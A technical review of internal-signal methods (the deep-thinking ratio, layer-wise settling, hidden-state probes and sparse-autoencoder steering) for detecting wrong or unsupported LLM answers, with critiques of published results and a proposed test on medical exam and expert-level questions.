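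*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) uses the same two settings but requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in all later layers. Under this rule, "stenosis" settles at layer 9 and the ratio doubles to 40%. This is probably the better rule for a medical evaluator, who would want to know about a late switch between two diagnoses. Yauw and colleagues also rescale each hidden state with the model's final normalisation step before reading it, which Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't show. Ratios from the two versions are not comparable.

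### Results on mathematics and science

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four benchmarks. Six of the variants were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Three of the benchmarks contain competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). The fourth, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions and is the closest to medicine.

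Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the answers by deep-thinking ratio into five equal groups, then calculated the correlation between ratio and accuracy across the groups. They did the same for response length and four measures of confidence. The best of those four was self-certainty, which measures how far the output probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. These are the mean correlations over the eight variants, with length reversed so that a positive number means shorter answers were more accurate:

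| Benchmark | Deep-thinking ratio | Self-certainty | Shorter length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| All four | 0.687 | 0.605 | 0.594 |

The ratio had the highest average correlation with accuracy, but it was not reliable for every model. On AIME 2024, the correlation was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. An evaluator who trusted the answers with the highest ratios would have done worse than chance in both cases.

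On GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the four confidence measures beat the ratio for six of the eight variants. Picking the best of four after seeing the results favors the confidence measures, but self-certainty alone beat the ratio for five variants. The ratio's average correlation was still higher because of DeepSeek-R1-70B, where the ratio's correlation was 0.885 and self-certainty's was −0.532. Without that model, self-certainty averages 0.93 and the ratio 0.87. The ratio may be most useful for models whose output probabilities are misleading, though one model is weak evidence for this.

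#### Why five groups make the correlation look strong

Averaging answers into groups removes most of the variation between individual answers, so even a tiny effect can produce a high correlation. Suppose accuracy in the five groups is 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%. If the groups are evenly spaced, the correlation across them is 1.0, but across individual answers it would be about 0.03. The AUROC would be 0.52, barely better than guessing.

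Chen and colleagues' grouped correlations don't show which measure is better at picking out wrong answers. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on GPQA-Diamond, they report a correlation with accuracy of 0.911 for low output entropy and 0.847 for shorter length. Furuya and Tanimura (2026) tested the same model at the same effort on the same benchmark in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, and the order was reversed, with an AUROC of only 0.57 for output entropy and 0.77 for shorter length. The two teams may have calculated entropy slightly differently. Chen and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the deep-thinking ratio.

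A correlation based on only five points is also noisy. If there were no real relationship, a single model and benchmark would still give a correlation of 0.69 or more about one time in ten. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the average over all 32 combinations.

#### Dependence on the settings

The result also depends on how one measures distance. Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure with no upper limit. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation changed from 0.869 to −0.698. They suggest that the Kullback–Leibler version is numerically unstable, which is plausible, but an evaluator without labelled answers could not have known which version to believe.

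The comparison of values for the threshold and the depth fraction used GPT-OSS-20B at high effort on GPQA-Diamond, a combination that is also one of the 32 in the results. A threshold of 0.25 weakened the relationship, while changing the depth fraction mattered less. Anyone using the ratio in medicine should choose these settings before looking at the test questions.

Chen and colleagues warn that ratios may not be comparable between models or reasoning modes, so an evaluator can't use one cut-off for all of them. When GPT-OSS-120B ran at higher effort, its ratio fell and its accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the extra computation goes into writing more tokens instead of revising each one more deeply.

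### Is the ratio a proxy for length?

Shorter answers tended to be right more often, and they may also tend to have higher ratios. For example, GPT-OSS-120B answered the same geometry problem twice, once incorrectly in 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%, and once correctly in 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%. Choosing the shorter answer would have worked as well here as choosing the one with the higher ratio.

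Repetition could plausibly explain such a link. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, common words such as "and" settled early, and the answer, 13, settled earlier after the model had written it once. A long response that keeps returning to the same ideas would contain more tokens that settle early. In medicine, repeating the patient's history might lower the ratio without affecting the quality of the reasoning.

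In 12 of the 32 combinations, shorter length had a higher correlation with accuracy than the ratio. The ratio's overall lead comes entirely from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, the only variant whose longer answers were usually better. Without it, the average correlation is 0.75 for shorter length and 0.68 for the ratio. The ratio could still be useful for a model that writes too little, but for the other seven variants an evaluator could have done about as well by counting tokens.

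A proper test would check whether the ratio still helps predict correctness after controlling for length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) did this for a different signal, the lowest average confidence over any 2,048-token stretch of the reasoning. A small reasoning model answered 500 mathematics problems 16 times each. The signal's AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same problem was 0.585 on the harder set and 0.625 on the easier one. After Mallappa removed the part of the signal that length could explain, these fell to 0.486 and 0.520, which is chance level. The deep-thinking ratio may be less sensitive to length because it is an average over all tokens, not a minimum, but nobody seems to have checked.

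### Comparing answers and comparing questions

Chen and colleagues computed their correlations across all the answers to all the questions in a benchmark. A high correlation could mean that the ratio tends to be higher for better answers to the same question, or only that it tends to be higher on easier questions.

If every answer to an easy question has a ratio of 20% and every answer to a hard one has 15%, the pooled AUROC can look good, as in the earlier example of pooling exam and expert-level questions. But the ratio doesn't help you choose between two answers to the same question.

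The opposite can also happen. Suppose the ratios are:

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (20 right, 5 wrong) | 16% | 12% |
| Hard (5 right, 20 wrong) | 22% | 18% |

Within each question, the right answers have higher ratios than the wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. Over all 50 answers, the AUROC is 0.36, because the hard question has higher ratios and more wrong answers. A hospital that used a high ratio as a sign of reliability would accept most of the wrong answers.

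A hospital deciding whether to use an answer or consult a specialist has to compare answers across different questions. Comparing answers to the same question helps with choosing the best of several attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested that second use. Two models each answered every question 48 times, and the researchers took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. On GPQA-Diamond, this raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 67.8% to 69.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, compared with a vote among all 48. They calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens and stopped the answers with lower ratios there, which halved the computation. Selecting by self-certainty did better for GPT-OSS-120B (76.0%) and worse for Qwen3 (68.2%). The main comparison doesn't include a vote among 24 answers chosen at random, which would take about the same amount of computation.

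On AIME 2025, a 50-token prefix gave 94.7% accuracy, against 94.0% for the full response and 92.0% to 92.7% for prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens. These differences may be noise, because AIME has 30 problems a year and the whole range is less than one problem. It is also hard to see how the first 50 tokens could show how much useful work the model will do, since at ratios like those in the geometry example they would contain only seven to ten late-settling tokens.

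In comparisons across questions, answers that settle late have sometimes been more likely to be wrong. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers recorded the layer from which the chosen letter remained the top-ranked answer. Wrong answers tended to settle later. Of the 85 published correlations between lateness and being wrong, 81 are positive, but only 27 are above 0.3.

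On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, which would correspond to an AUROC of very roughly 0.6 to 0.7. Kim, Yoo and Oh conclude that when an answer settles is largely independent of uncertainty, since right and wrong answers mostly settled at similar layers. For two of the five models, the gap between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model was more accurate, so a more capable model might show a clearer signal.

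These results show that an evaluator can't assume late settling is a good sign. They don't contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, who averaged over thousands of reasoning tokens instead of looking at one answer letter.

### What late settling could mean on a medical question

Suppose doctors usually treat an infection with a certain drug, but the patient's kidney function rules it out. The usual drug might rank highest in the model's earlier layers, then a safer one might overtake it in later layers once the model has combined the two facts. Late settling would then be a sign of useful computation. With a rare disease that the model has learned little about, three diagnoses might stay almost equally likely until the last layers, and late settling would instead be a sign of unresolved doubt. The plain-language summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long* for the 2026 ICML conference describes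 late-settling words as the difficult ones, which fits both explanations.

Early settling is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the model has learned the answer well, or that it has applied a familiar pattern without accounting for what makes the case different. In the mARC-QA question about a patient born without a brain who is on a blood thinner, a model could wrongly settle early on bleeding in the brain.

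The ratio doesn't distinguish between these cases because it leaves out the provisional predictions and the probability of the final one. An evaluator could record both. A late switch from one drug to another, ending at a probability of 0.95, fits the first explanation better than a late choice among three diagnoses that ends at 0.40. Whether this works on real medical questions is unknown.

Research on what different layers do gives some reason to expect weaker results in medicine than in mathematics. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that knowledge depends mostly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) mapped where five models process medical facts, partly by removing layers and measuring how much the answers worsened.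 In Llama 3.3 70B, most of this processing happened in the first half of the network, with symptoms mainly in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40 and drugs in layers 15 to 45. *MedProb* (2026) found that trained probes could usually extract clinical information from very early layers of medical models that also read images.

DeepSeek-R1-70B is a further-trained version of the same Llama model. It has 80 layers, so its deep-thinking tokens settle at layer 68 or later, well after the layers that seem to handle most medical facts. If the model has learned a wrong fact, its prediction could therefore settle early and still be wrong. This argument is indirect, because the layers that process a fact in the question don't necessarily determine the layer at which the next token settles.

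### Other layer-by-layer measures

Researchers have tried several other ways of measuring depth, and these can give different results for the same model. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) compared three of them on models carrying out multi-step tasks. For MiniMax-M2, a measure based on changes in the hidden states put the effective depth at 26% to 47% of the network. One measure based on the logit lens put it at 89% to 94%, and another put it at 100%. Whether a prediction counts as "late" therefore depends on exactly how depth is defined.

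A stricter definition can also make nearly every token appear to settle late. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), a token settles at the layer from which the top prediction stays the same until the end. Most of the six models settled late by this definition. In the models that use all their parameters for every token, the layers above the average settling point held only 7% to 24% of the parameters. If most tokens settle near the end, the share that do so can't vary much between answers. Yauw and colleagues report a similar problem with the deep-thinking ratio, which flagged too many tokens in their tests to be a useful signal on its own.

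The most informative layer may also differ between tasks. *TriLens* (2026) measures the entropy of each layer's provisional prediction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most informative layer was layer 4 on one set of reading questions and layer 27 on a set of trivia questions. An evaluator who uses the test questions to pick the best layer will overestimate how well the method works.

Furuya and Tanimura's own measure, StALT, is the closest to a test on knowledge-heavy questions. It adds up how much the hidden states change from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change them most. They tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and split the subjects into science and engineering (STEM) and the rest. The second group includes health, along with subjects such as law and history. The table gives AUROC for five reasoning models:

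| Model | StALT, STEM | StALT, other subjects | Change between layers, other subjects | Shorter length, other subjects | Token probability, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

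StALT did clearly worse outside STEM for all three Qwen3 models, where token probability did as well or slightly better. For GPT-OSS-20B, StALT was close to chance in both groups, and length worked much better. The amount of change between layers, a simpler measure that is more like the deep-thinking ratio, had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.63 outside STEM. Health is only one of seven subjects in the non-STEM group, so the result for medicine could be stronger or weaker than these figures.

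The nearest direct evidence from medicine comes from MedMCQA, a set of exam-style questions. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included it in a comparison of methods for detecting wrong answers. Two of the methods, CoE-R and CoE-C, combine the size and direction of the change in hidden states from each layer to the next. For Llama-3.1-8B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.51 and CoE-C 0.56, compared with 0.62 for output entropy and 0.67 for semantic entropy. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, CoE-R scored 0.47 and CoE-C 0.62.

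Srey and colleagues argue that such scores depend on right answers always following the same pattern across layers, which is not true of every model and task. Their alternative is a small classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong, using output entropy and how widely a token's hidden states are spread across all the layers. It reached 0.76 on MedMCQA for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.67 for Llama-3.2-3B, where it was no better than semantic entropy. The layers seem to contain some information about errors on medical questions, but a fixed rule may not extract it.

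### A test on medical questions

A direct test could start with two models that Chen and colleagues used, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, each at one fixed reasoning setting. If the ratio failed, the choice of model would then be a less likely cause. After removing faulty questions, the evaluator would give the models 300 exam-style questions from MedQA and 300 expert-level questions from MedXpertQA. The two sets should match in specialty, question type and length.

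The evaluator would also need to cut MedXpertQA's ten options to four to match MedQA. This makes lucky guesses more common, and a smaller run with all ten options would show how much that affects the results. The models may have been trained on both public sets, so clinicians should write some new questions at each level of difficulty.

With 25 answers per question, the two models would produce 30,000 answers to the public questions. Storing the full prediction at every layer would take about 16 megabytes per token for a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000. But the software can calculate each layer's divergence and then discard the prediction, as *TriLens* does with its entropies, so it stores only 32 numbers per token.

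The evaluator should keep Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 and depth fraction of 0.85, and calculate the ratio with both settling rules, the first close match and the lasting one. Repeating a sample with the tuned lens would show whether the results depend on how well the logit lens decodes the earlier layers. Calculating the settling depth of the diagnosis or drug name separately would also help, because a few important tokens may have little effect on an average over thousands.

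To compare different questions, the evaluator would take one random answer to each and calculate the AUROC of the ratio within each set. With 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the margin of error would be about 0.07. Repeating this with the other 24 answers to each question would reduce sampling noise, but would not replace having more questions.

The evaluator would compare answers to the same question by calculating an AUROC for each question and averaging the results. Only questions with both right and wrong answers can be used. In Mallappa's study, these made up 31 of 200 problems in one set and 96 of 300 in the other. A strong model may give such mixed answers on few MedQA questions, so the evaluator should run a small pilot before deciding how many questions to use.

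Both comparisons should include response length, the probability of the chosen letter and the agreement among the 25 answers. The evaluator should then remove the part of the ratio that length explains, as Mallappa did, and recalculate the AUROC. If the ratio no longer does better than chance, counting tokens would be simpler. If it still does, the evaluator should check on separate questions whether adding it to the simpler signals catches more wrong answers.

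The most important comparison is between the exam-style and expert-level sets. If a high ratio goes with right answers on one and wrong answers on the other, a hospital would need to know how hard a question was for the model to interpret the ratio. Even if the relationship runs in the same direction on both sets, a cut-off chosen on MedQA may transfer badly, as Jev's confidence threshold did. The evaluator should choose the cut-off on the exam-style set, apply it unchanged to the expert-level set, and report how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

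## Reading likely errors from hidden states

A fixed rule such as the deep-thinking ratio relies on an assumption about which internal pattern goes with a right answer. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, learns the pattern from answers already marked right or wrong. It can find patterns nobody thought of, but it can also learn something irrelevant, such as which words are common in the questions the model got wrong.

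Researchers use probes to support three claims that need different evidence. Showing that the hidden states contain some information requires a probe that predicts it on new examples better than a classifier given only the words. Showing that the model uses the information requires an experiment in which changing the hidden states changes the answers. Showing that the information helps to predict errors requires a probe that outperforms simpler signals, such as the probability of the answer letter, on questions it was not trained on.

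### Building a probe

The evaluator runs an open-weight model on a set of questions and saves the hidden state of one token after every layer. This is often the last token of the question or of the answer. The evaluator then marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0) and fits a logistic regression for each layer:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the probabilities match the marks as closely as possible. Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the fitted weights were 0.8, 0.5 and −1, with b = 0.2. Adding b to the weighted sum gives 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, so p = σ(0.8), or about 69%.

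Real hidden states are much longer, with 2,560 numbers in Gemma 3 4B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. With 4,096 weights and only 300 questions, a probe can nearly always fit the marks perfectly, even if the marks are random. The evaluator therefore fits the probe on one group of questions, picks the best layer on another, and measures AUROC on a third. A penalty on large weights also reduces overfitting.

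Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that a linear probe on hidden states did about as well as more complex classifiers. On general question sets, 128 to 256 marked answers were usually enough to train a useful probe. But a model that gets 95% of MedQA right would make only about ten errors on 200 questions, which is too few for a probe to learn from.

A high AUROC can partly reflect a probe's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84, but the AUROC was only 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so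 part of the 0.84 came from telling the two groups apart.

David also stopped every solution at 512 tokens. Of the 1,500 solutions, about 570 reached that limit and about 620 were wrong. The probe may partly have predicted which solutions would reach the limit.

### Ruling out wording and topic

If a model does badly in paediatrics, a probe that only detects words like "infant" will predict its errors better than chance. To check for this, evaluators can train a second classifier on the words of the questions alone, or leave a whole topic or source out of the training and test the probe on it. They can also shuffle the correct/incorrect labels and refit the probe, which should bring AUROC down to about 0.5. If it doesn't, information has leaked from the test questions into the training.

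In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) applied all of these controls to the related question of whether hidden states reflect how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. The study used 20,611 short claims with evidence graded high, moderate, low or very low. The probes read the hidden state of each claim's last token in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

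| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, new claims from the same sources (median) | 0.718 |
| Probe trained on shuffled grades (median) | 0.448 |
| Classifier that sees only the words | 0.789 |
| Probe within a single source (median) | 0.599 |
| Probe on topics left out of training (median) | 0.580 |
| Probe on a grading system left out of training | 0.520 |

The hidden states contain information about the grade, but a classifier using only the words predicted it better than a probe trained on the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the word-based classifier didn't improve it for any of the 22 models. The probe performed close to chance on a grading system left out of the training, so it had apparently learned the vocabulary of particular sources. Larger models did not give better probes, and the best one came from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study.

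When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, they chose the right one 22% of the time, against 47% for the probe. This comparison favors the probe because it had learned how common each grade was from its training claims, while the models had no access to that information. About 49% of the test claims had a low grade, so always answering "low" would have beaten the probe. Rank correlation with the true grade is a fairer measure because it gives no credit for always choosing the same grade. It was 0.34 for the probe and −0.03 for the stated grades, so the models' own answers were uninformative.

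The task may also have been unfair to the models. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trial reports, and their grades depended on each trial's rank on an automatic risk-of-bias score. A doctor could not work out a trial's rank from one sentence about its result.

Tayebi Arasteh also concludes that the models represent evidence strength separately from truth. On a set of claims chosen so that grade and truth were unrelated, the probe for evidence grade did not predict whether a claim was true (AUROC 0.504). But it predicted the grade almost perfectly (0.999), probably because the high-grade and low-grade claims came from sources with different writing styles. The probe may have been detecting the source, which would not help predict truth.

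### Detecting ambiguous questions

Some questions leave out a fact that a safe answer depends on. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the AU-Probe to detect such questions before the model answers. AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question and would remain even if the model knew everything about medicine.

The CV-MedBench benchmark pairs clear questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedExQA with vague versions that a language model wrote by removing clinical details, replacing specific descriptions with general ones, or adding mild contradictions. Human reviewers agreed in more than 95% of cases that the new versions were ambiguous, fluent and still on the same topic.

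The probe has the same form as a correctness probe, but it learns from questions labelled clear (0) or ambiguous (1) and reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. After training on 960 examples from MedQA and MedMCQA, it had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on new questions from both sets, for all four models tested. On MedExQA, which it had not trained on, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. Asking the models directly whether a question was ambiguous gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.83 across the three sets.

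Scores this close to perfect suggest there may be a shortcut. Exam writers wrote the clear questions and a language model wrote the vague ones, often by cutting details, so length and style alone might separate them. None of the six alternatives in the main comparison is a classifier that uses only the words. A good control would be for the language model to reword the clear questions too, without removing anything. The good result on MedExQA doesn't rule out a shortcut, because its vague questions came from the same rewriting process.

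Liu, Li and colleagues also simulated a system that asks for missing details, by replacing each vague question the probe flagged with its clear original. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points on average, and from 48.6% to 59.4% for Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA. However, every question in this experiment was vague, so a system that always asked for details would have gained about as much. The improvement therefore shows how much the missing details help, but is little evidence of how well the probe works.

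The AU-Probe scores how ambiguous a question is, not whether the answer is right. A clear question about a rare disease could get a low score even if the model answers it incorrectly. An evaluator could use the probe to set aside questions that lack a necessary fact, then use other signals to look for errors in the rest.

### Answers that the model does not give

*MedProb* trained probes to choose the right answer themselves, using the hidden states of models that read medical images. Averaged over three sets of image questions, Gemma-4B got 57.1% right when prompted normally, while a probe on its hidden states got 79.5%. For Gemma-27B, the figures were 69.0% and 82.0%. Using probes therefore narrowed the accuracy gap between the two models from about 12 points to 2.5.

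These results suggest that the hidden states contain more information about the answer than the models' outputs do. But each probe was trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples, while prompting used none. From these examples, a probe can learn patterns in a question set, such as how often "yes" is the right answer. InfiMed-RL-3B, a medical model trained on data from the same benchmarks, averaged 78.8% with ordinary prompting, about the same as the probe on Gemma-4B. Training on similar questions may therefore explain much of the probes' lead. Training a probe without the images would show how much it learned from the questions alone.

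A hospital could treat a difference between the probe's answer and the model's as a warning sign. The accuracy figures don't show how well that would work, because the probe and the model might give the same wrong answers.

### Changing the hidden states

A probe can read information that plays no part in the model's answer. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states while the model is running. Many of them use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into features that are easier to interpret. It approximates the hidden state as a weighted sum:

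h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is how active that feature is for the current token. The autoencoder has many more features than the hidden state has numbers (16,384 against 2,560 for Gemma 3 4B), but its training keeps nearly all the activities at zero. Researchers read the passages where a feature is most active and guess what it represents, such as drug doses or a question about prognosis. They can then boost the feature or switch it off and see whether the answer changes. As a control, they can make an equally large change in a random direction.

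#### Triage

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used this tool to study why models judge urgency differently when the answer format changes. They gave three small models 60 patient descriptions and four levels of care to choose from, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Gemma 3 4B chose an acceptable level in 55.0% of cases when it had to reply with a letter, and in 71.7% when it could reply freely. Gemma 3 12B did better with letters (81.7%) than with free replies (71.7%).

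A probe on the hidden states over the case description could tell whether the emergency department was an acceptable choice, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. AUROC was lower at the token just before the answer letter, at 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one, and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the format mainly affects how a model turns its representation of the case into an answer.

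The evidence for this is limited, as the paper partly acknowledges. The case description came before the formatting instructions, and a token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so the hidden states over the description had to be the same in both formats. Qwen3-8B also chose an acceptable level in 75% of the multiple-choice cases, so the information about urgency probably wasn't lost. The five layers above the one studied may have reintroduced that information, or the probe may have missed it. The probe used sparse-autoencoder features, which left about 34% of Qwen's hidden state unexplained.

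When the researchers switched off or boosted the format-related features in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. Randomly reassigning the letters A to D had much more effect, raising the model's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%. The researchers also cite an experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B that found a 53-point gap between what could be read from the hidden states and what the model did. Four kinds of intervention did not reliably close that gap. Tayebi Arasteh pushed the hidden states of six models towards stronger or weaker evidence, but the certainty the models expressed changed no more than it did with a push in a random direction.

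#### Medical reasoning

The MedQA audit by Liu and colleagues was part of a larger paper in which they also tried to improve a model's medical reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They then looked for the features that were most active around words typical of reasoning, and boosted those features while the model answered.

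| Question set | No boost (%) | Boost of 2 (%) | Boost of 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
| PubMedQA | 70.8 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| MedMCQA | 50.5 | 52.2 | 52.5 |

The gains on MedQA and PubMedQA were statistically significant, but the one on MedMCQA was not. Doubling the boost made the reasoning much longer without a clear further gain.

This is better evidence than the triage results that a model uses its features, but it has gaps. Boosting random features by the same amount would show whether the choice of features mattered. Liu and colleagues describe the boosted features as top-performing, and if they chose them by their accuracy on the test questions, part of the gain would be luck. They caution that they have not shown that boosting a feature corrects the type of error it seems related to. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a feature's activity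 could warn a doctor that an answer is wrong.

A single feature can matter for a narrower behaviour. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that six medical models that read images changed between 8% and 58% of their answers when the question was reworded. In MedGemma 4B, one feature in layer 17 varied with the question's framing, and an experiment that directly altered this feature gave evidence that it plays a causal role.

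#### Cancer staging

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) tested GPT-5, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM-70B on 355 systematically altered versions of cancer cases that physicians had checked. Changing only the prompt format shifted cancer staging accuracy by more than 50%. The models also gave a definite stage for cases that lacked the information needed to determine one.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens from 50,000 hospital notes. In MedGemma, the most active features mainly identified particular words, and the less active ones reflected the words' meaning in context. In OpenBioLLM, the information was spread evenly across features. A tool that keeps only the strongest features could miss the context in MedGemma but not in OpenBioLLM, which is a reason to check such tools separately for each model. The two models differ in size, base model and training, so the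 comparison can't show what causes the difference.

### Predicting wrong answers and unsupported statements

On medical exam questions, a probe trained on a model's hidden states may not predict errors any better than measures based on the model's output. In the MedMCQA comparison by Srey and colleagues, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 for Llama-3.2-3B. Semantic entropy, which is computed from the model's output and needs no training on marked answers, did slightly better for both. The same type of probe did much better on trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B.

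Their own classifier, which did better for Llama-3.1-8B, reduces each token to three numbers, which they call internal variance. Two of them are the output entropy and the overall spread of the hidden states across the layers. The third, circular variance, measures how much the direction of the hidden states changes:

c = 1 − |average of the hidden states after scaling each to length 1|

If the hidden states after every layer point in the same direction, their average has length 1 and c is 0. If there are only two layers and their hidden states are at right angles, the average has length 0.71 and c is 0.29. The classifier uses patterns in the values of c over the whole answer, so it can respond to a spike at a single wrong word.

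Locating the wrong word is especially useful in long texts, where most statements are right. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) looked for unsupported statements in 200 summaries for patients leaving hospital, half written by doctors and half by a language model. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the patient's hospital record did not support.

An open-weight model reads each summary twice, once with the hospital record and once without it, and the software measures how much the record changes the probability of each token:

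change = log p(token with record) − log p(token without record)

If a drug name has a probability of 0.40 with the record and 0.02 without it, the change in log probability is log 20, or about 3.0. If the probability is 0.03 in both cases, the change is 0, and nothing in the record seems to support the drug. A classifier combines this change with up to several hundred other measurements, including hidden states, attention and nearby medical terms.

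With two medical models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the best version of the classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94, while eight methods adapted from other tasks reached 0.72 at most. Most of those methods did not learn from the experts' marks, so part of the classifier's lead comes from training on them. The most consistently useful measurements were the probabilities of neighbouring tokens and the effect of the record on the model's output scores, so the result is only weak evidence that errors can be read from hidden states alone.

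There are also many false alarms despite the high AUROC. In the summaries a language model wrote, about 2% of tokens were unsupported. Precision, the share of flagged tokens that really are unsupported, averaged at most 29% across all thresholds. On the doctors' summaries, where 7% of tokens were unsupported, it averaged up to 55%. The two sets contain only about 290 and 110 unsupported passages, so these figures could change on a larger sample.

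Reverse Probing checks text that already exists, so a hospital could use an open-weight model to check summaries from a closed one. However, the method needs a source to compare the text with, and it can't flag something important that the summary leaves out.

### From exam questions to expert-level ones

An evaluator would probably train a probe on exam-style questions, which are plentiful and have answer keys, and then use it on expert-level ones. None of these studies tests such a probe on MedXpertQA. The closest evidence comes from studies that used other question sets, training a probe on one and testing it on another.

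*From Signals to Transfer* compared 19 types of measurement on seven general question sets, which included short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Probes on raw hidden states and attention did best when the training and test questions came from the same set. They lost much of their lead on other sets, especially when the type of question also changed. More compact measurements, such as internal variance and the highest output probabilities, transferred better. More complex classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones, probably because they had learned more patterns specific to one set.

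Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, included medicine in a similar comparison. They measured how widely each attention head, a part of a layer that weights the earlier tokens, spreads its attention:

spread = 1 − Σ aⱼ²

Here aⱼ is the share of attention that token j gets. The spread is 0 if one token gets all the attention and 0.75 if four tokens share it equally. A wider spread is associated with wrong answers. The spread averaged over all heads, which requires no training, had a mean AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five question sets, including MedMCQA. A hidden-state probe trained in one domain and tested in another scored 0.739. Training on answers labeled right or wrong therefore gave almost no advantage once the domain changed.

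Both figures may be too high. Ostmeier and colleagues limited replies to 768 tokens and removed cut-off replies only from the training data. A cut-off reply counts as wrong and is also long, so attention can spread over more tokens. The score may partly have detected replies that reached the token limit.

A probe can also become poorly calibrated on new questions while still discriminating well. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AU-Probe's AUROC was 1.00 on both MedQA and MedExQA, but its ECE rose from 0.05 on MedQA to 0.25 on MedExQA. A threshold chosen on MedQA could therefore flag too many or too few questions on MedExQA.

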